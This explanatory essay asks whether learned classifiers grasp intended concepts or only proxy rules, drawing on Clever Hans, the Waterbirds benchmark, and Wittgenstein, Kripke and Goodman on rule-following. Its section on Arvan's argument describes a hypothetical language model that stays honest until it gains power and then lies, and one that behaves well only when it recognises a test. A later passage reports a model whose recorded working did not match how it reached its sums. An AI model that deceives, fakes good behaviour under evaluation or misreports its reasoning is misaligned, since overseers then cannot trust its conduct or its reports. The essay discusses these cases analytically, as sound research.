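# Whether a Learned Classifier Has the Intended Concept or Only a Proxy Rule

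## Classifiers, intended concepts and proxy rules

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are programs that sort chest X-rays by whether they show signs of pneumonia. Developers build most modern classifiers by collecting example inputs, labeling each with the correct category, and running a training procedure that finds a rule that reproduces those labels. The category the developers have in mind, such as "waterbird" or "true statement", is the *intended concept*. But the procedure uses only these examples, in which other features usually accompany the intended concept. A feature that accompanies the concept in the training data but is not part of what the concept means is a *proxy*. A rule that sorts by a proxy is a *proxy rule*, and it can classify nearly every training example correctly.

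Before computers existed, psychologists studying animals had to work out whether a learner had the intended concept or only a proxy rule.

### Clever Hans and the painted maze

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, spell words, name the weekday of a date and identify the discordant note in a chord. His owner, a former mathematics instructor named von Osten, asked the questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a forefoot. Hans also answered strangers correctly while von Osten was away, which made fraud hard to believe. That September, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no tricks.

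Oskar Pfungst, a Berlin psychologist, worked out what Hans was doing and described it in *Clever Hans* (1911). Someone nearby had always known the right answer, so Pfungst began by testing Hans when nobody did. He showed Hans number cards, in some trials with nobody present able to see them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the results, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

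So Hans needed something from the questioner, and tests with large blinders showed that it was visual. He answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. With a smaller pair of blinders that von Osten had supplied, Pfungst could not tell in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peered round the edge, and Hans answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as trials without sight, which made it appear that Hans needed no visual signs.

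Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the cue. After asking a question, a person bent slightly forward to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the person's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. To check this, Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six such trials had the same result. Later, in the laboratory, Pfungst played the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people each concentrated on a number. All but two of them made the same involuntary movement, which was seldom as large as a millimetre.

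Hans had performed in public for months without anyone discovering the cue, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer. A hundred more such performances would have improved his record without exposing the cue.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) tell a similar story in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Rats that seemed to have learned to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls were in fact using the smell of the paints. Their success had been surprising because rats have crude colour vision, and it vanished once the experimenters controlled for smell. The evidence is much thinner than Pfungst's, since the paper cites no published experiment. One of its authors heard the story from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s and got it confirmed by email in 2019.

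Machine learning has its own stock example, which is probably not true. As the story usually goes, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed on new ones, because it had learned to tell cloudy days, when the tanks were photographed, from sunny days, when the empty woods were photographed. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that gathers versions of the story going back to 1992, found no primary source. The details also vary. In some versions the tanks were photographed on sunny days, and in others the network detected the time of day or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The essay traces the legend to a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Laveen Kanal, who worked on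 such a project, remembered it as a success.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly in X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could make reasonably good predictions from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

### What training adjusts, and what a held-out test measures

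An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers. The classifier combines these with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and puts out a score for each category; the category with the highest score is the verdict. During training, a program feeds in labelled examples and computes a *loss*, a number that is large when the right category scored low. It works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The goal is the setting of the weights, $\theta$, with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

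$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. The formula depends only on the scores on the training inputs, so two rules that give the same scores on all of those inputs have the same loss, even if their scores differ on other inputs. The data then give no reason to prefer either rule.

Engineers test a classifier by holding back a random part of the examples, training on the rest, and measuring accuracy on the part held back. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training images, since it would do badly on the held-out ones. The test does little to expose a proxy rule, because the held-out examples come from the same *training distribution*, the population of cases that supplied the training examples. A proxy that goes with the concept in the training examples will go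 with it in the held-out examples too.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are enough to classify the held-out pictures correctly: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. The network used position. On pictures where position no longer predicted shape, it did no better than guessing.

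Geirhos and colleagues call a rule of this sort a *shortcut*. It does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one, where the intended rule would still work. "Shortcut" and "proxy rule" cover nearly the same rules, but "proxy rule" refers to what the rule sorts by, while "shortcut" refers to where it fails. A classifier can have a proxy rule without any observed failure if nobody tests it on cases where the proxy and the concept diverge. Both terms also depend on what somebody wanted the classifier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the pictures themselves makes it a mistake to sort stars from moons by position.

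An input on which the intended concept and a proxy rule give different verdicts is a *disagreeing case*. Write $c(x)$ for the verdict of the intended concept on an input and $p(x)$ for the verdict of the proxy rule. If the labels are right, the accuracy of the proxy rule on any population $D$ is

$$\text{accuracy}_D(p) = 1 - P_D\big(p(x) \neq c(x)\big)$$

or one minus the share of disagreeing cases. A proxy rule therefore scores well wherever disagreeing cases are rare. They need not stay rare. A *distribution shift*, a change between the cases seen in training and the cases met in use, can make them common, and the accuracy then falls although the rule is exactly what it was.

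### The Waterbirds images

The standard worked example is a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs of birds from an existing collection, cut each bird out along its outline and pasted it onto a new background, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds such as gulls, puffins and terns count as waterbirds, as do waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, and every other species counts as a landbird. In the training set they put 95% of the birds of each kind on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the validation and test sets they divided each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022)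 lists the resulting counts for the training set:

| Group | Training images | Verdict from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that reads only the background and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it finds water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. On the validation and test images, where background and bird are unrelated, it is right 50% of the time, because half the birds of each kind stand on the matching background. On the 240 training images where background and bird disagree, it is right 0% of the time. The same rule's accuracy differs across these sets because the share of disagreeing cases rises from 5% to 50% to 100%. *AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version of the data, in which every training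 bird stands on its matching background. The background rule scores 100% on that training set, so no training image separates it from the intended concept.

Real networks fall somewhere between the background rule and the intended one. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a common image network, and reported two figures for it. One is average accuracy, with the four groups weighted as in the training set, so that it stands in for an ordinary held-out test. The other is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group the network classifies least accurately. The network's average accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 95.0% for a rule that ignores the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average could have hidden an even worse result. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training mix, so a network with an average error rate of 2.7% could misclassify all of them.

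They also trained the same network with a strong penalty on large weights, and again stopping after one pass through the data. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 95.7% and 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 21.3% and 6.7%. Judged by average accuracy alone, the three networks would have seemed about equally good.

Training accuracy did not reveal the problem either, since the network with 60.0% accuracy on its worst group at test time had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It may have more or less memorized those 56 and relied on the background in most other cases, though the scores alone are not enough to establish that. Researchers still use Waterbirds as a benchmark, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, report 89.5% accuracy on the worst group with a method that adds synthetic training images.

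However, errors in the dataset caused some of the shortfall. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the background photographs already had birds in them and that some landbirds were labelled "waterbird", so a network that correctly classified one of those as a landbird was marked wrong. After both defects were corrected, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. *MaskTune* did not rerun the training on the uncorrected images for this comparison, so differences in the training set-up may account for part of the gain. Still, label errors seem to explain a good deal of what had looked like reliance on the background.

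*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) counts three mislabelled species in the best-known test for proxy rules, and a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds. All three names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds. *MaskTune* attributes the errors to similar names. The most likely explanation is that somebody assigned the labels with a text search, which is itself a proxy rule.

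### Three questions about a trained classifier

To say that a network "learned waterbirds" is to run three questions together.

Which rules fit the examples depends only on the data, so one could work on this question before training anything. In Waterbirds, the intended concept fits the training labels except for the towhees and similar cases, while the background rule fits 95.0% of the labels. The rule "Go by the background, except in these 240 images" fits all of them, as do countless other rules that nobody would think to write down.

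The data alone can't show which rule this particular network uses, because networks trained on the same images can end up with different rules, as the spread from 60.0% to 6.7% suggests. Finding out requires experiments on the network itself, much as Pfungst had to experiment on the horse.

A network that uses the right rule may still lack the concept. Suppose a network sorted every bird correctly by its bill and feet, on any background. It would still have no information about swimming or fishing, and a biologist might say that it can pick out waterbirds without knowing what a waterbird is. Whether the biologist is right depends on what having a concept requires, which philosophers dispute.

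## Telling rule-following from mere agreement with a rule

Saying that a network uses a rule can mean either that it conforms to the rule or that it follows it. A network *conforms* to a rule if its outputs are the ones the rule requires, for whatever reason. It *follows* the rule if the rule guides it, so that an output that departs from the rule counts as a mistake. A chess player follows the rules of chess, so moving a bishop along a row is a mistake. Planets conform to the law of gravitation without following it. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for something missing from their calculations, not for an error by Uranus, and found Neptune.

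Even a birdwatcher who only wants right answers from a classifier has a reason to ask what guides them, because nobody can check that they conform to the intended rule on every input the classifier might receive. The horse Clever Hans gave answers that conformed to the rules of arithmetic for months, and Pfungst could say when they would stop conforming only once he knew what produced them.

### Wittgenstein's pupil and Sellars's bees

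Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), mainly in sections 185 to 202. He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2 and has passed tests on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way as before. He seems to have understood "add 2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on", which fits all his earlier answers.

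The teacher can explain the rule again, for instance as "write the next number but one", but the pupil may apply those words in his own way past 1000 too. Any action fits some reading of the rule. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes the resulting paradox from section 201: "no course of action could be determined by a rule".

Ghojogh and Ghojogh (2026), in *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following*, give a numerical example. The series 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is to double each number, with 10 if the rule is to add 2 and 4 by turns, and with 7004 under a cubic formula that they supply. One can build such formulas at will. The expression $n^2 - n + 2$ gives 2, 4, 8 and then 14. The product $(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$ is zero for the first three places in the series, so adding any multiple of it leaves those three numbers alone:

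$$f(n) = n^2 - n + 2 + k(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

The fourth term is then $14 + 6k$. Setting $k$ to 1165 makes it 7004, and other values of $k$ can make it any other number. A longer series has the same problem, since the product can include another factor for each extra number.

Wittgenstein called the paradox a misunderstanding that arises from supposing that people must always interpret a rule before applying it. He thought there must also be a way of grasping a rule that shows in what people call "obeying the rule" and "going against it" from case to case. Following a rule is in this sense a practice, which people learn through examples and correction. In section 202, he adds that nobody can follow a rule privately, because thinking one was following it would then be the same as following it.

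The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars worried about how anyone could enter such a practice. If learning a language meant obeying its rules, the learner would already need a language in which to understand them. In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars answered that a creature can behave as it does because of a pattern it has no idea of. His example was the dance by which a bee directs other bees to nectar. No bee intends the dance as a whole, but bees make its separate turns and wiggles because of what dances of that shape did for earlier bees. Sellars thought that children begin to speak in much the same way, with adults who know the rules shaping what they say.

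A trained classifier fits Sellars's description fairly well. The training procedure adjusted the weights until the outputs agreed with the labels, so the pattern in the labels helps explain the outputs, although nobody wrote a rule into the network. This doesn't settle which pattern shaped the network. On the 4,555 Waterbirds training images in which bird and background match, training the classifier to attend to birds would have rewarded the same outputs as training it to attend to backgrounds.

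### Quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke turned Wittgenstein's remarks into an argument about meaning. He presented it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held the resulting view, so they attribute it to an imaginary philosopher called Kripkenstein.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. (The exact figure doesn't matter, because everybody has added only finitely many numbers.) Somebody asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic then suggests that in the past you always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

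$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If so, you should have said 5 in order to use the word as you used it before. The sceptic does not dispute that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The dispute is about what you meant by "plus", and it goes like this:

1. If you meant plus and not quus, some fact about you makes that so.
2. That fact has to show why 125 is the answer you *ought* to give, considering what you meant. A fact that only predicts your answer is not enough.
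3. Your past answers cannot supply it, because they agree with both functions.
4. Instructions you gave yourself cannot supply it either. You may have told yourself to count out two heaps, push them together and count the result. But you have only ever counted heaps of limited size, and by "count" you may have meant something that comes to 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it.
5. A mental image or a special feeling of meaning plus would not help, since you would still have to apply it to new cases, and you could apply it in more than one way.
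6. So no fact makes it true that you meant plus. The same reasoning works for every word and every speaker, including you at this moment.

Kripke's sceptic argues that even complete evidence, covering everything you have ever done and everything in your mind, would not settle what you meant. The argument therefore doesn't depend on other people having too little evidence.

### Grue

Nelson Goodman had published a puzzle with a similar odd word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time $t$, a thing is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before $t$, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the same observations, but they make conflicting predictions about the first emerald dug up after $t$.

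Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is defined using a date by arguing that this depends on which words one starts with. Let *bleen* describe things that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise", and would object that our word is defined using a date. Goodman proposed trusting the words that people have already used in many successful predictions, which he called entrenched.

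Goodman assumes we know what "green" and "grue" mean and asks which prediction the evidence justifies. Kripke's sceptic grants all the arithmetic and asks what somebody meant. Both problems arise with classifiers. Developers who want to know how a network will label the next thousand images have Goodman's problem. They have Kripke's if the network labels a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird and they want to know whether it has misapplied its rule or correctly applied a different one.

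### Replies to the sceptic

Many people answer Kripke by appealing to dispositions, the ways a person would respond if the occasion arose. Before anyone mentioned 68 and 57, you would have said 125 if asked for their sum, and perhaps meaning addition by "plus" consists in such facts. Kripke had two well-known objections. The first is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to give their sum, and your dispositions fit any function that differs from addition only on numbers of that size. The second is that people are also disposed to make errors. Some regularly forget to carry, and if their dispositions settled what they meant, they would mean a strange function on which they never go wrong. One can try to count only the answers they would give under ideal conditions, but it is hard to specify those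 conditions except as the ones in which people add correctly.

Kripke also considered whether a calculating machine has the addition function built into it. A real machine handles only numbers up to some size, and its parts wear out. He argued that whether a given output is a malfunction depends on what the machine's designer intended, which nobody could determine by examining the machine alone.

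The dispositional answer seems to suit a trained network better than a person in one respect. The network's weights do not change in use and determine an output for every image it can accept, so it does not run short of dispositions. But the objection from error is harder to answer for a network. If its rule is whatever function its weights compute, it never makes a mistake. The ResNet50 that misclassified two fifths of its worst group in Waterbirds applied that rule correctly to every image. Those outputs are errors only by a standard from outside the network, which is what the people who built the dataset wanted it to learn.

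Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) raise a related doubt about language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. One could treat a model's learned next-word probabilities as dispositions that extend to any new text. They argue that this works if new text resembles the training text in the relevant ways, and that the sceptic will ask what justifies assuming it does.

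Simplicity is a more promising answer to Goodman than to Kripke. Addition is simpler than quaddition, and scientists generally prefer simple hypotheses. Kripke replied that simplicity helps to choose between hypotheses about some fact, while his sceptic denies that there is any such fact. The difficulty in Goodman's case is that a speaker of the grue language would find "grue" the simpler word. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) argues that one has to define the complexity of a theory's assumptions together with what counts as a direct measurement. This seems to help, because an instrument can register green from the light alone, whereas a detector for grue would also need a clock, and whether a device contains a clock does not depend on anybody's vocabulary.

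David Lewis proposed a bolder answer to Kripke in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He called properties *natural* if they mark real similarities between things. On his view, a word means the most natural thing that fits people's use of it, so "plus" means plus rather than quus, which is a gerrymandered function. Kripke's reply about simplicity doesn't apply here, because Lewis treats naturalness as part of what meaning consists in. The drawback is that one has to believe in a ranking of properties that holds whatever anybody thinks.

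Appeals to simplicity or naturalness rule out the contrived rules that philosophers devise, but they do little to rule out the proxy rules that trouble developers. "There is water in the background" is about as simple as "this is a waterbird", and it may well be more natural, since the waterbird category groups gulls with ducks. Developers would in any case need to measure which rules a particular training method tends to produce.

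In a formal result from learning theory, a learner starts by assuming that every emerald is green and gives this up if it meets one that is not. If it eventually sees every emerald, it reaches the truth after changing its mind at most once. Barman and colleagues object that the result assumes that "green" keeps the same meaning throughout, which is what Kripke's sceptic disputes. The learner also never finds out that it has seen every emerald, so the result would not reassure anyone at a particular moment.

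Kripke's own answer was *communal correction*. He accepted that no fact about an isolated person settles what that person means, but held that we may still say someone means addition if their answers agree often enough with ours. We correct people whose answers don't agree, which restores a difference between seeming right and being right. *Machines of Meaning* similarly traces the norms of language to its social function. But communities are finite and fallible too. If everybody forgot to carry in some rare kind of sum, Kripke would have trouble explaining why they were all wrong. John McDowell thought that Kripke had already gone wrong by assuming, like the sceptic, that understanding a word always takes an act of interpretation. Someone brought up in the practice of adding understands "68 plus 57" without having to interpret it.

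Barman and colleagues point to a further gap for language models. A speaker lives among people who keep correcting them, while a model under test is scored against a benchmark, which is an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases. The contrast is less sharp than this suggests, because developers correct models during training and release new versions in response to complaints. Their other observation, that a practice can establish which answer is correct without showing what ability produced it, seems to me more useful for testing.

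In "Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules" (2011), Hannah Ginsborg adds a sense of fit to the dispositional account of meaning. A child learning to count by twos says 42 after 40 and feels that 42 fits what came before. Ginsborg calls this feeling primitive because it does not rest on already knowing the rule, which the child may be unable to state. A parrot that has learned to squawk "42" after "40" has the disposition without the sense of fit. On this account, someone means plus by a word if they tend to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57 and take that answer to fit their earlier uses of the word.

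Ginsborg's account clearly distinguishes following a rule from conforming to it, without the regress that worried Sellars. But Wittgenstein's pupil also felt that 1004 fitted what he had written before, and somebody who forgets to carry might feel the same about their answer. The sense of fit does not separate their mistakes from correct answers, so Kripke's objection from error applies here too. By Ginsborg's standard, most classifiers would also merely conform, like the parrot. A network's score for "waterbird" measures how strongly it favours that verdict over the alternative, not whether the verdict fits its earlier ones.

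Philosophers have not agreed on any of these answers, but developers don't need to settle the matter. They can take their own understanding of "waterbird" for granted and use it to judge what counts as a mistake. They still have to find out what in the images the network responds to, and whether it will respond to the same thing in new conditions. Those are empirical questions, and the sceptic's argument gives no special reason to think they can't be answered.

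### Arvan's impossibility argument

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can reliably find out what a language model has learned, and so nobody can reliably align it with human values. A model can learn a practically infinite number of functions, and researchers observe it in only a tiny share of the situations it could face. In Arvan's example, a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and lie from then on. Both functions fit exactly the same data up to that moment. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with any later one. Arvan thinks that examining the model's internal workings does not help, because this also yields only finite evidence.

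The academic paper behind the article goes further, concluding that a misaligned model is always vastly more probable than an aligned one, because for each aligned function there are infinitely many misaligned ones that fit the evidence. Arvan recommends handling AI the way societies handle people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad.

But the same argument also applies to people. A friend who has been honest for thirty years has behaved exactly like someone who will be honest only until next March. *Kripkenstein* (2009), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, says the original paradox seems to show that nobody can mean anything by their words, "which seems absurd". If people can still understand and trust one another, rival rules that fit the evidence do not by themselves make knowledge impossible. Arvan's remedy, deterrence,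 also depends on such knowledge. It works only if we can tell from past cases how someone will respond to a threat, and "gives in to threats until next March" fits those cases too.

Arvan could answer that we know far more about people than about language models. People share our biology and grow up as we did, while a language model may recognise a test and behave well only during it. This is a serious worry, but it depends on particular facts about models, which researchers can study, so it is no longer an argument that alignment is impossible in principle.

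The step from "more numerous" to "more probable" is also weak, because it assumes that every function that fits the data is equally likely. If that were true, a trained network would nearly always fail its held-out test, since far more of the functions that fit the training images get new images wrong than get them right. Networks usually pass, so training evidently favours some functions over others, though it may favour a proxy rule over the intended one, as it can on Waterbirds.

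Demichelis (2026), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, draws a milder conclusion from similar philosophy. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and who cannot settle whether the word refers to the rabbit or, say, to some part of it. Demichelis argues that machines face this problem too, and that people interpreting a model can only partially understand its underlying rules. Partial interpretations can still be useful, just as translators can do their jobs despite the linguist's problem.

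### Alignment as training in a practice

The philosophers Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya also start from Wittgenstein, but they end with suggestions for training. They argue that people are misaligned to begin with, and that even a mathematical rule can be applied in different ways. Shared psychology, social groups and culture keep the ways people apply rules similar. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya therefore count a machine as aligned if it does what people expect when they give it an instruction, whatever its inner states.

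This is why longer instructions only partly help. In one of their examples, somebody tells a machine to store oranges as compactly as possible, and it squeezes them. The instructions could forbid squeezing, or list everything else the person cares about, but no list covers every situation. They would rather have the machine observe people carrying out instructions in many settings, with information about who those people are. They also suggest that trainers mark the machine's attempts as satisfactory or unsatisfactory without giving reasons, since the reasons would be further instructions it could misread. Their third proposal is to build separate systems for groups with different expectations. They had not tested any of these proposals, and they concede that none settles what to do where no practice exists yet, such as whether the time a chess player spends putting back pieces they knocked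 over counts against the limit for the move.

Later work on written principles for AI supports the diagnosis. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that ambiguity arises when people draft vague or inconsistent principles, and also when even well-drafted principles are interpreted inconsistently in different contexts. The ambiguity then passes into the model's training signal.

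The proposed remedy is less convincing, because examples of a practice are also finite. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya recommend feedback that gives verdicts without reasons. Waterbirds provides this kind of feedback, and networks trained on it learned to use the background. A wider range of settings would help only if it included birds on the wrong backgrounds. They also contrast people, who can reassess an unforeseen situation, with machines, which follow formalisms deterministically. This contrast fits older software better than language models. A language model's computation may be deterministic, but no one programs it with a guideline for each case.

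### Models with the rule in front of them

Barman and colleagues tried to test rule-following directly by giving language models a rule and making the inputs larger while keeping the rule the same. They tested ten models with openly available weights, none larger than 70 billion parameters.

One experiment used 214 pairs of school word problems. In one pair, the first problem is about Janet, who has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the solution as a formula, $(a-b-c)d$. It was then given its own formula and the quantities from the second problem, about a laboratory that makes ceramic blanks, and had to work out the second problem's answer. Barman and colleagues call success at this last step *transfer*. Transfer accuracy for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was 86.9% with ordinary quantities and 43.5% when the largest quantity had 13 digits. For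 Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

Most of Qwen3-32B's drop in accuracy with very large quantities seems to come from arithmetic on long numbers rather than from errors in its formulas. It wrote 191 formulas correctly, and in those cases it reached the right answer 181 times with ordinary quantities and 90 times with very large ones. When the researchers skipped the formula and gave it the large quantities with their variable names, it scored 45.3%, about the same as with the formula.

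Another experiment gave the model a procedure for addition. At each step the model had to add the last remaining digits of the two numbers and any carry, write down the last digit of the result, and pass on the new carry. For 95 + 17 it should write 2 and carry 1, then write 1 and carry 1, and finish with 112. The model had to record every step before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers.

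Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct execution of the procedure. Even that count may be too high, since according to an appendix to the paper, lenient scoring still found no correct execution, which is hard to reconcile with the 24. Across all lengths, Qwen3-32B removed the last digits correctly in over 99.9% of steps but got the new carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as a constant guess would. In one case, its recorded steps for 55,900 + 40,560 led to 100,000, but it then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 28 of its 594 correct sums matched the result of its recorded steps.

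Qwen3-32B got half the carries wrong but 90% of the sums right, so it wasn't just making occasional slips in the supplied procedure. It must have found most of the sums in some other way, like a pupil who knows the answer and makes up the working. It may still have been following the rule of *addition*, because there are many ways to add. We can tell from the written steps whether the model used this procedure, but Kripke's question was about which function somebody means.

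The way accuracy falls gives some evidence on that question. If a model had the right function and the same small chance of a slip at every digit, a score of 90% at five digits would imply $0.9^7$, or 48%, at 35 digits. Qwen3-32B scored 39%, which is not far off. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct started at 82%, which would imply 25%, and it scored 0%. Smaller models that Barman and colleagues trained on addition themselves show a much steeper drop:

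| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

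A steady rate of slips could not take Lucie-7B's accuracy from 98.6% to 13.6% over a two-digit increase in length. The drop looks more like quus, with a boundary where the training examples stop. But a model may also fail at the boundary because it cannot keep track of the digits in a longer number, and Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this from a failure to apply addition. The last row of the table suggests that keeping track of digits matters a good deal. When the researchers told Qwen3-0.6B each digit's column, but gave it no procedure for carrying, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits past the boundary rose from 0% to 34.2%.

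These scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. The models were small or mid-sized, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, which would have let it work at length before answering. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports a better result on tasks that used invented languages. All the models tested there showed some evidence of following every rule except the hardest. Those models, which included GPT-4o, were not the newest either.

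Perfect addition of 35-digit numbers would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, since the model might still diverge at 36 digits. But there is a practical way to test whether a particular failure is a slip or the result of a different rule. People who slip tend to make scattered errors and correct many of them when they check, while someone who has learned a different rule repeats the same wrong answers and gets them again on checking. Giving a model time to check its sums and seeing which errors remain would help to tell the two apart.

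## Deciding what possessing a concept requires

A network that sorts birds correctly can have the concept of a waterbird by one standard of *concept possession* and lack it by another. Some standards require only correct sorting, while others also require the ability to reason about waterbirds, or to think about them when none is in view. Anyone who wants to test for a concept therefore has to choose a standard first.

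### Pigeons and photographs

The least demanding standard for possessing a concept is being able to sort examples from non-examples. In 1964 the Harvard psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland applied this standard to pigeons. Delius, Emmerton and colleagues describe the procedure in *Picture-object recognition in pigeons*. Hungry pigeons looked through a transparent pecking key at 80 colour slides in random order, half of which showed a human figure. Pecking earned grain only when the slide showed a person. After about 700 trials the pigeons pecked more at the slides with people. When they were then shown 80 new slides, they immediately preferred the ones with people.

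The birds could not have memorised the new slides. Herrnstein and Loveland concluded that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when it needs one (quoted at the start of Pusch, Clark and colleagues' 2022 review, *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*). But the new slides were of the same general kind as the old ones, so a bird using a proxy rule would also have passed.

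Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the experiment to trees, water and one particular woman, whom a photographer followed from time to time for about a year. Eleven pigeons took part, each working on one category. After about 75 training sessions, each category had ten tests of 80 new pictures. The score for a test came from comparing every picture that belonged to the category with every picture that did not:

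$$\rho = \frac{U}{n_{+}\,n_{-}}$$

Here $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of pictures in and outside the category, and $U$ is the number of pairs, one picture of each kind, in which the bird pecked faster at the picture from the category. Random pecking gives a score of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The birds' median scores averaged 0.85 for trees, 0.79 for water and 0.79 for the woman.

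A bird using a simple proxy rule would have misclassified some of the pictures. Most of the birds correctly did not respond to a picture of a stick of celery, which is green and leafy but not a tree. Most also did not respond to pictures of the woman's husband wearing her scarf or of a different woman in her apartment. However, at least three of the four birds tested on pictures of the woman misclassified a picture of her child, who appeared with her in some of the rewarded pictures. Those birds may have been using the child as a proxy for the woman.

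Herrnstein and colleagues also chose sets of pictures that they themselves found easy or hard. Nine of the eleven birds fell to roughly chance level on the hard pictures, which suggested to the researchers that birds and people were looking for much the same thing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a tree that people can barely see also shows less green and fewer branches, so a bird relying on either feature would do worse too.

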